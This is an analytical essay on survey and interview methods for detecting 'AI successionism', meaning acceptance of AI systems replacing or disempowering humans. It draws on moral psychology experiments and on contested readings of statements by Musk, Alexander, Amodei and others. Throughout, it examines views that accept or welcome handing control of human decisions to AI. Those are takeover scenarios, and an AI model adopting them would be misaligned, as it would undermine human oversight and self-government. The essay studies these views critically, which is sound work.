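Thiel often disputes the questions he is asked. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, Tyler Cowen asked him which number would show that a long economic stagnation had ended. Thiel said he disagreed with the premise, because the future isn't fixed and people decide whether stagnation ends. Cowen had only asked how anyone would recognise the end, and hadn't claimed that the future was fixed. A hesitation from Thiel is therefore weaker evidence of doubt about humanity than the same hesitation from someone who usually gives straight answers.

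The readings also depend on where each writer stops quoting. Heer prints the qualification in full. Comment inserts a pause before the "yes" and cuts Thiel off after "But". Letra P's later article *Peter Thiel, el anticristo y la doctrina del escape* recalls that he cast doubt on humanity's survival but omits his "yes". A reader who saw only that article might take him for a successionist.

His words about "us" solving our problems suggest that he wants existing people to live on in another form, but they don't show whether he would mind if people died out and AI systems carried on. Douthat could have described each future and asked about them separately.

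### Stories that people don't believe

Thiel said that the question bothered him, but other respondents reject a premise without saying so. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with stories about AI replacing humans, so the evidence here comes from research on other stories.

The best-known of these stories comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. A brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling on a college vacation. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that nobody was harmed. When they interviewed 31 students, 20% initially called the act OK, and 32% did so after an interviewer challenged their reasons. Many of the others eventually said they couldn't explain why it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral verdicts come from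 feelings.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. On average, the undergraduates gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences. Every one of them rated at least one part below 40.

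The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. The interviewer told nearly all of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from a printed list fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet at the end, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, most explained that they had felt pressed, or thought they were required, to answer as if there were no harm. The interview had made them much less willing to voice their beliefs while hardly changing those beliefs. An interviewer who keeps reminding people that the AI successors are happy may likewise lead them to stop mentioning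 doubts they still have.

In the third study, 53 students gave their verdict and then, four weeks later, said what they could believe about the story. Of these, 68% disapproved of the act and 68% couldn't accept that it would have no bad consequences. Only 14 students both accepted the story as harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Four of the 14 had disapproved, and after the researchers interviewed them, only one still disapproved without a reason. Another of the four explained that his written answer of "not OK" had reported the prevailing norm, which he didn't share.

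Experiments on Nozick's experience machine found similar resistance. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), 84% of participants refused to plug in to the original machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who refused, or about 29% of all participants, had disregarded one of the stipulations. Some said they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick had stipulated that everyone else could plug in too. Löhr (2018) found that 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality had either rejected part of the story or added something to it, compared with 39% of laypeople.

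De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story by telling participants that they had been living in the machine by mistake and asking whether they wanted to return to their real lives. The wording, quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), included an offer to erase their memory of the conversation if they stayed. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison. The encyclopedia article gives only the 13%, which greatly exaggerates the effect of the reversal. De Brigard concluded that people value whatever life they already have. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, set out to test another explanation, that people don't want to lose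 their relationships.

De Brigard's reversal would also work for AI. Researchers could ask half the respondents whether AI systems should take over from humans. They could ask the other half to suppose that AI systems had secretly made every major decision since 1950, and then ask whether humans should now take over. If both halves preferred the existing arrangement, the usual objection to AI rule would come partly from a dislike of change.

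Most participants in these experiments were students, and the samples were often small. Readers of the sibling story also have to set aside what they know about families, while nobody has experience of AI rule, so disbelief could be more or less common with AI. Disbelief would probably still push the ratings in a similar direction, because a respondent who doubts a reassuring detail will judge the outcome more harshly.

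Suppose Ines, who is invented, would rate extinction at 10 if she were sure that conscious, happy AI systems followed it, and at 90 if the successors felt nothing. A questioner stipulates that they are happy, and she gives that only one chance in four. Her rating comes out at

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 90 = 70

Anyone scoring the survey would think she cared about the survival of the species, as Carla does, but she objects mostly because she doubts that machines can be happy.

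### When the premise seems nearly impossible

A critic of the AI Impacts survey argued that we learn little from asking people who think human-level AI is extremely unlikely whether it would be good or bad, because it might not be a priority for them even if they thought it would be very bad. A defender replied that the median respondent gave the machines described in the question a 50% chance of existing within 45 years.

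The critic is right about priorities, but such a person still has a view on whether displacement would be bad. If new evidence raised their probability of displacement to 30%, that view would determine whether they sided with Carla or Dev.

A better reason to distrust such answers is that people who suppose something they think nearly impossible must also change many of their other beliefs, and the question rarely specifies which ones. Someone who thinks humans would never give up power willingly can make sense of AI rule only by imagining a conquest, and so will rate a different scenario from someone who expects a gradual handover. A questioner can describe how the AI systems came to power, but a longer description gives respondents more to disbelieve.

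A survey can also lack an option for people who reject all the others. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked its expert panel to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. One critic objected that respondents could not choose "none of these" and that even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious, with AI handling roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A co-author of the survey replied that "best match" covered worlds slower than the slow scenario, that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that extra scenarios would have made the survey more tiring. The institute later corrected its report, which had presented the predicted shares of the panel as probabilities.

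The defence is reasonable because "slow or slower" is a usable category for a forecast. But someone who thought the slow scenario was about right would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was absurdly fast. If a survey asked people to judge three futures and offered no other option, its results wouldn't show who found none of them believable.

### Checking the premise and letting people reject it

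The most direct remedy is to ask respondents, after they rate a world, how far they managed to believe each part of the description, from 0 to 100. Without such a check, Royzman and colleagues' third study would have seemed to show that most students condemned a harmless act. Dropping the doubters would shrink the sample, however. Only about a third of those students accepted that there would be no bad consequences, so a survey of 1,000 people that lost doubters at the same rate would end with about 320. People who find it easy to believe in happy machines also probably like AI more than others do, so dropping the doubters would exaggerate support for AI succession. It would be better to publish both groups' ratings side by side.

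A premise check also can't show that the doubt caused the verdict. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, argue that endorsing a reason on a list is poor evidence that a person's judgement rests on it. When they excluded only participants who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it in their own words straight after the story, they again found evidence of dumbfounding. In their second study, few people applied the harm-based reason consistently in other situations. Someone who dislikes the thought of AI successors may likewise tick "I don't believe that they are conscious" because it sounds respectable. Respondents should therefore explain their rating in their own words before they see any list of doubts.

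Researchers then have to classify those explanations, and they can mistake a value judgement for a misunderstanding. Weijers treated people who called the experience machine scary or unnatural as having imagined things that weren't in the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing to plug in. A researcher who classified "I don't want machines in charge" as a misunderstanding would discard the kind of value judgement the survey was meant to find.

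The other direct remedy is to offer "I reject the premise" as an answer. The evidence for it comes mainly from surveys that left out an answer people needed. The philosopher Rowland asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, one in contact with reality and one in a machine. More than 90% said the stranger should choose the real one. But, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they couldn't answer that the lives were equally good, so anyone who saw no difference had to choose one.

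An option to reject the scenario will also attract people who would rather not think about the question. Researchers could estimate how the option affects the average rating by offering it to a random half of the respondents. Suppose 30% of that half took it and the rest gave an average badness rating of 50, while the half without the option averaged 59. Those who took the option would then have averaged about 80, because 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59. Researchers would also want to ask them which part of the scenario they rejected, and could still ask them for a rating.

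### Question order, anonymity and hidden items

The model questionnaire randomises the order of its first two questions because a person who has just called displacement very unlikely may feel free to call it terrible, or may feel silly taking it seriously. Royzman and colleagues varied the order of some questions and put the one most likely to make students pessimistic last. In their third study, they also separated the verdict from the questions about belief by four weeks. Disapproval and disbelief were still correlated (0.60), so the students were not merely matching answers on the same page.

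Randomising the question order is easy to set up but needs many respondents. If badness ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a survey needs about 1,130 people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two orders. AI Impacts analysed more respondents than that in its latest round, but most of the experiments above had far fewer. Even a clear difference wouldn't show which order gave the truer ratings.

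Anonymity is meant to stop people giving the socially safe answer, but there is little evidence that it would matter here. The man who told Vox's reporter that human extinction was fine spoke without his name attached, but nobody asked him the same question on the record. Royzman and colleagues measured how much their students wanted to make a good impression, and found almost no correlation (0.02) with their verdict on the siblings. However, their scale was not very reliable, and students answering for course credit risk less than an AI developer whose employer might read the answer. A proper test would randomly assign developers to answer anonymously or under their own names.

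Anonymity makes it harder for the researcher to confirm that a respondent is an AI developer, or to check months later whether their answer has changed. In a small company, a job title and an age may be enough to identify someone anyway.

A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researcher. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four ordinary statements, such as "I expect to change jobs within five years", and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth statement, "It would be acceptable to me if AI systems replaced humanity." If the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.16, about 6% of people accept the fifth statement. The ordinary statements need to be ones that few people would all agree with, because anyone who agrees with all five reveals their view.

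Survey researchers have long used this method on subjects such as racial prejudice and vote buying, but no published study seems to have used it on AI displacement. It would need a very large sample. If the number of statements that people agree with has a standard deviation of one, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, too wide to distinguish even the top of Critch's estimate of 1% to 10% from zero. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 38,000 respondents, nearly twice as many as AI Impacts invited to its latest survey. A direct question would need about 460 for the same margin if the true share were 5%.

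Choosing statements that make most people's counts similar could cut the number considerably. But a list experiment still gives only a total for each group, so it can't pair a person's valuation with their forecast. It could estimate how many developers would accept replacement, but not whether those developers are the ones who expect it.

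## What an answer shows about the person who gave it

An interviewer usually wants to know about the person in front of them, unlike a researcher running a list experiment. Even a clear, sincere answer to a fixed-outcome question can mislead. The interviewer may mistake someone who expects displacement and talks about it calmly for a successionist, even though that person doesn't want it to happen. This is a false positive. Someone who insists that humanity must survive may count digital beings as humanity, in which case listing them as an opponent of replacement would be a false negative.

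False positives matter a great deal when successionists are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 AI developers are successionists, a share in the middle of Andrew Critch's estimated range. An interviewer correctly flags 40 of the 50, but also flags 10% of the other 950, so only 30% of the 135 people flagged are successionists. If a follow-up question then clears nine tenths of the people flagged by mistake and loses a tenth of the real successionists, 36 successionists and about 10 others remain, which raises the share of successionists to about 80%.

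### Expecting displacement without wanting it

In November 2026, Teslo quoted an AI company employee who thought permanent disempowerment was unavoidable but "not my preferred outcome". He would be easy to flag by mistake. He spoke so casually that she compared his remark to stating "a banal fact about tides". If an interviewer had asked him whether AI rule would be acceptable, he might have said yes because he was comparing it with extinction, which he feared most. Asking whether he would prevent AI rule if he could do so safely would have removed that ambiguity.

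The argument that followed was about "handoverism", Scott Alexander's word for trusting aligned AI systems with control for humans' own good. Others soon used it for resignation too. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of it, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies. Parekh says the views she describes range from welcoming a benevolent superintelligence to accepting one to avoid something worse.

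Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote, so the estimate is one newcomer's impression. It also groups together people who disagree. If 35 people in a group of 100 hold "some version", 30 of them might be resigned to the handover and 5 eager for it, or the other way round. Only the resigned would accept a safe way to prevent it.

The venture capitalist Bill Gurley added to the confusion on 16 November. In a post that Parekh reproduces, he wrote that many in AI believe humanity "should—or inevitably will" hand control of the world to AI. "Should" expresses a value judgement and "inevitably will" a forecast, so readers learn little about how common either view is.

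Alexander is a more complicated case. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he complained that critics were grouping people like him with "true successionists", though he later thanked commenters for pointing out that the essays he had cited do make the distinction. Torres (2026), *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes Alexander's October 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. In it, he contrasted giving scientists the time to solve the alignment problem with banning smarter-than-human AI forever, which he called "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". One reader, Will Solfiac, was shocked that so many AI safety people preferred human disempowerment in an AI utopia to carrying on without smarter machines. Torres went further and classed Alexander as a supporter of human extinction.

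Solfiac's reading has some support, because Alexander says he would let a fully aligned, godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity. The letter doesn't support Torres's reading, since a person can reject a permanent ban without wanting anyone to die out. Alexander calls AI systems killing humans or overriding their interests "very bad". He accepts displacement for the sake of humans but rejects human extinction, so an interviewer who must choose between "successionist" and "not successionist" will get part of his view wrong either way.

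### Counting digital people as humanity

Torres's *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* is about the opposite error. Torres calls Silicon Valley's dominant worldview "TESCREAL", an acronym for a group of futurist ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. According to Torres, most people who hold this worldview want a posthuman species to take over from ours, but many reject AI successionism because they want to become those posthumans themselves. They could sincerely say yes if asked whether the human race should endure.

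Torres's examples are Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Altman has argued that "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised. Amodei has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he says this carries risks. Neither appears to want unrelated AI systems to replace humans.

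Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans would live alongside biological humans, from a "replacement view", on which they would take our place. Torres argues that coexistence would not last, because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted, so our species would die out. This is a forecast, whether or not it is right. Someone who wants coexistence and expects it to last may be naive, but they don't want humans to die out. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, and the argument about resources is no evidence of what he wants.

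The obvious reply to Torres is that a person can reasonably welcome becoming digital and dread being replaced by strangers. Someone who chooses to have their mind copied into a computer may see this as going on living. Their memories and attachments would continue, and nobody else would have to do the same. Commenters on *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about such a future. One asked what a good outcome could look like if human uploads were an example of things going badly. Another granted that a humanity still alive and well, and changed only by "normal transhumanism", would be pretty excellent.

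The reply justifies using separate words for the two groups, but it doesn't answer Torres's complaint that a question about AI successors alone will miss one group. People who think a digital copy of a person is not that person will regard a world of uploads as one in which everybody has died, so they have good reason to want to know who would accept it. Questions about three described worlds can distinguish the groups, and the table shows how a typical member of each group might answer.

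| | AI rules and humans live well | Only uploaded humans remain | Only AI remains, and it flourishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned to AI rule | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Handoverist | Good | Varies | Bad |
| Hopes to become digital | Varies | Good | Bad |
| Successionist | Varies | Acceptable | Good |

The last column separates successionists from everybody else, but only the middle column identifies Torres's group. The first row also matches the answers of someone who thinks AI rule is bad and avoidable, so the interviewer also needs the person's forecast to recognise resignation.

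### Musk's bootloader post

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk has used it as a metaphor for humanity since August 2014, when he tweeted that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. He gave a value judgement and then a forecast, and it was clear that he disliked what he expected.

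On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that "Propagating super intelligence to the stars is a great success condition for a biological ...". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found this terrifying and concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had revealed his true views. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) took him to mean that humanity would fulfil its cosmic purpose by building an AI "that tramples us all". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was milder. It said Musk had recast his old warning so that spreading superintelligence could count as success, but was still concerned about AI safety. Parekh put him among the resigned.

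Torres lists Dean Ball of OpenAI among those who read the post as a call for replacement. But Ball wrote only that Musk had claimed we are building a successor species for which humanity has been a bootloader, and asked another user whether Musk was right. Ball attributed to Musk a belief about what is happening, but didn't say whether Musk welcomes it.

The post allows all these readings because it never mentions what happens to humans. Someone can think that reaching the stars would be a fine achievement for a bootloader and still hope to be more than a bootloader. Musk was also answering a post pointing out that he had called the technology "SI" in 2014, so he may have been playing on his own old joke. Zvi Mowshowitz, who examined one of Musk's interviews in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls him an unreliable narrator who often says things that are plainly false.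 A single post from him is therefore weak evidence for any of these readings.

Musk's longer remarks are more informative and suggest that he accepts displacement. Mowshowitz concluded from the podcast that Musk didn't seem very concerned about human survival and would be content so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. The Turkish business magazine Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that Musk predicted humans could lose control of AI completely within ten years and might be to it roughly what chimpanzees are to us. He said that even if there were a button to stop AI, nobody should press it, because the most likely result is extraordinary abundance for everyone. Someone who refuses on those grounds accepts disempowerment because he expects humans to live well, and he might press the button if he expected them to die.

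This question would have decided between the readings: "If the only way to keep humans alive were never to send superintelligence to the stars, would you give up the stars?" A successionist of the kind Marcus fears would say no. Someone who wants both would say yes, and so would someone who is merely resigned, because the question gives them a choice they believe they don't have. The questioner would need to add that "humans" means people with human bodies. Otherwise, someone who hopes to become digital could say yes and mean only that uploads should survive. Mother Jones did ask Musk's AI company, xAI, whether successionism was company policy, but xAI did not immediately respond. Even a denial would have been weak evidence of Musk's own view, because companies seldom adopt policies on whether humanity should continue.

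### Whether expectation produces approval

An interviewer who finds that someone both expects displacement and accepts it may want to know which came first. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) proposes that people often accept displacement because doing so relieves discomfort. People who build AI know the arguments that it may be dangerous, but they also want to see themselves as good. They feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread catastrophe and want to be on the winning side, and they grew up believing that technology generally makes life better. An ideology that treats AI's triumph as desirable or inevitable removes the conflict and lets them see themselves as heroes. Kulveit expects such ideologies to spread whether or not they are true.

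As evidence, he quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec calling future machines our "mind children", Richard Sutton comparing AI systems to children who must grow into their own beings, and a 2025 essay arguing that the only choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. The quotations show that prominent people have voiced these ideas, but not that anyone adopted them to relieve discomfort. Moravec was writing long before today's AI companies existed, so the strain of working at one can't explain his views, though it could explain why they appeal to the people who work there now.

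The rest is conjecture. Kulveit says that the discomfort is stronger the closer people are to the development of human-level AI, in time and in their social circles. A survey could check whether successionism is also more common among these people, but the same pattern would appear if people who already liked the idea were more likely to join AI companies. We can't tell from the mechanism whether successionism is true, since people can believe something for comfort and happen to be right. Kulveit acknowledges this by leaving the question aside.

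Kulveit also mentions other ways to relieve the discomfort, such as believing that "the risk is not that high". This belief lowers the forecast without changing the valuation. The same discomfort could therefore lead to both Anna's low forecast and Ben's mild valuation.

Evidence from an election shows that expecting an outcome can lead people to approve of it. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a study that gave people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win, just before the 2000 US presidential election. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if they opposed that candidate. An election matters much less than the end of human control, and voters know that another one will follow in four years. People who expect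 a permanent loss might accept it more readily because they have no hope of reversing it, or they might resist it harder.

Asking the same developers for their forecasts and valuations twice, a year apart, would help show which influences the other. If those who first gave displacement a high probability later softened towards it more than their colleagues did, that would suggest that expecting an outcome makes people more accepting of it. If those who first thought displacement most terrible later lowered their forecasts most, wishful thinking would be the better explanation. Both could happen at once. In the case of Teslo's employee, such a survey could show whether "not my preferred outcome" becomes a more favourable view.

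In his appendix, Kulveit says successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then act as though they had defended the bolder claim that the succession we are likely to get would be good. The bolder claim depends on a forecast of what the successors will be like. A questioner can therefore ask first whether any AI successor would be acceptable, and then how likely the respondent thinks we are to get one like that.

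### What people say and what they do

Someone who accepts displacement in a hypothetical may not be willing to help bring it about. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, but evidence from other fields suggests that hypothetical answers are an unreliable guide to what people do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock, but the participants didn't know that.) Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only read a description of the situation said they would.

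The researchers had also given people hypothetical dilemmas of the same type, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The answers didn't predict who would press the button, but they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision. This is a problem for the fixed-outcome question only if someone uses the answer to predict behaviour. That question is meant to show how bad people think a world would be, and in this experiment hypothetical answers were better evidence of people's thoughts and feelings than of their actions.

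Economists have compared what people say they would pay with what they pay when the money is real. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payment was 1.35, and a few very large ratios pulled the mean up to about 2.6. If this carried over, a person who said they would give $1,000 to prevent displacement would give about $740 at the median ratio and about $385 at the mean. Nobody can buy the survival of humanity at a fixed price, so these figures are no guide to the size of the error, but they are a reason to expect people to overstate what they would sacrifice, which affects every answer about tolerable risks or costs.

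People's actions don't reliably show whether they think displacement would be bad, either. Teslo's employee works on a technology that he expects to end human self-government. A successionist would do the same work, and so would a colleague who thinks displacement will never happen, or one who believes that a less careful company would otherwise build the technology. Only a choice that requires a sacrifice and that these people would make differently could tell them apart, such as whether to support a pause that would halve the value of their shares.

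### Diagnosis and loyalty test

Someone who asks a fixed-outcome question may want to find out which argument is worth having next. If so, "yes, I'd accept it" is as useful an answer as "no", and the respondent shouldn't be punished for giving it. In November 2026, however, askers increasingly used the question to make powerful people declare publicly that they were on humanity's side.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* describes one such episode. Axios reported that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also described an old company slide that envisioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei replied that he did not believe we should "surrender human free will" and that it was absurd to suggest he did. But giving up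 some decisions is a much weaker idea, and a person can consistently accept it while refusing to surrender free will. The article treats his denial as beside the point, because nobody had voted on whether to build the technology at all. That objection is to what his company does, and it would apply even if he sincerely dreaded displacement.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a clearer answer. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as saying, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, and said that a good future probably required the whole industry to depart from its "default path". This goes further than an oath because it commits him to a view of what has to change. But an executive who privately welcomed a handover would also have had good reason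 to write the sentence opposing one.

A public test has a legitimate use, because people who will live with the results are entitled to ask those building AI what they are aiming for, and critics can hold them to a recorded promise. Ball's lecture, published by OpenAI, adds a reason for urgency. He says the acceptance that human primacy will end is mostly left unsaid, "discernable only by implication", and nobody can argue with a view that its holders never state. But inferring what people want from implications can also produce false positives. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, says that Musk's post, Alexander's godlike AI, Amodei's essay on a benevolent future and the Anthropic slide all gave him the same feeling. That is a fair account of his own reaction, but using it to classify the four would group a joke, a conditional preference, a forecast and a slide together.

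Testing people in public also changes the answers that later questioners get. Sutton has said openly that he could accept human extinction, and if he is punished for it, less prominent colleagues will keep quiet. Some of this pressure is already visible among Kulveit's readers. One turned his counter-arguments into slogans such as "Love your neighbor, not computers" and "Nazis thought they were inevitable too", then felt bad about having made ammunition. Another warned that catchy phrases could polarise people.

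A survey can tolerate mistakes that an accusation can't. In the example of 1,000 developers, the interviewer flagged 13.5% of the group. If the interviewer knows that the question catches 80% of successionists and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, the true share is

(13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 5%

The correction depends heavily on the error rates. If the question flagged 12% of non-successionists, the estimate would fall to about 2%. Researchers could measure those rates by interviewing some of the respondents at length. Even with the correction, they could not identify which of the 135 flagged developers are successionists, and about 95 of them are not. When nobody can verify an executive's private opinion, it makes more sense to ask for a commitment that outsiders can check, such as what the company would stop building, and who outside it would decide, if its systems began to take over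 decisions that people now make.
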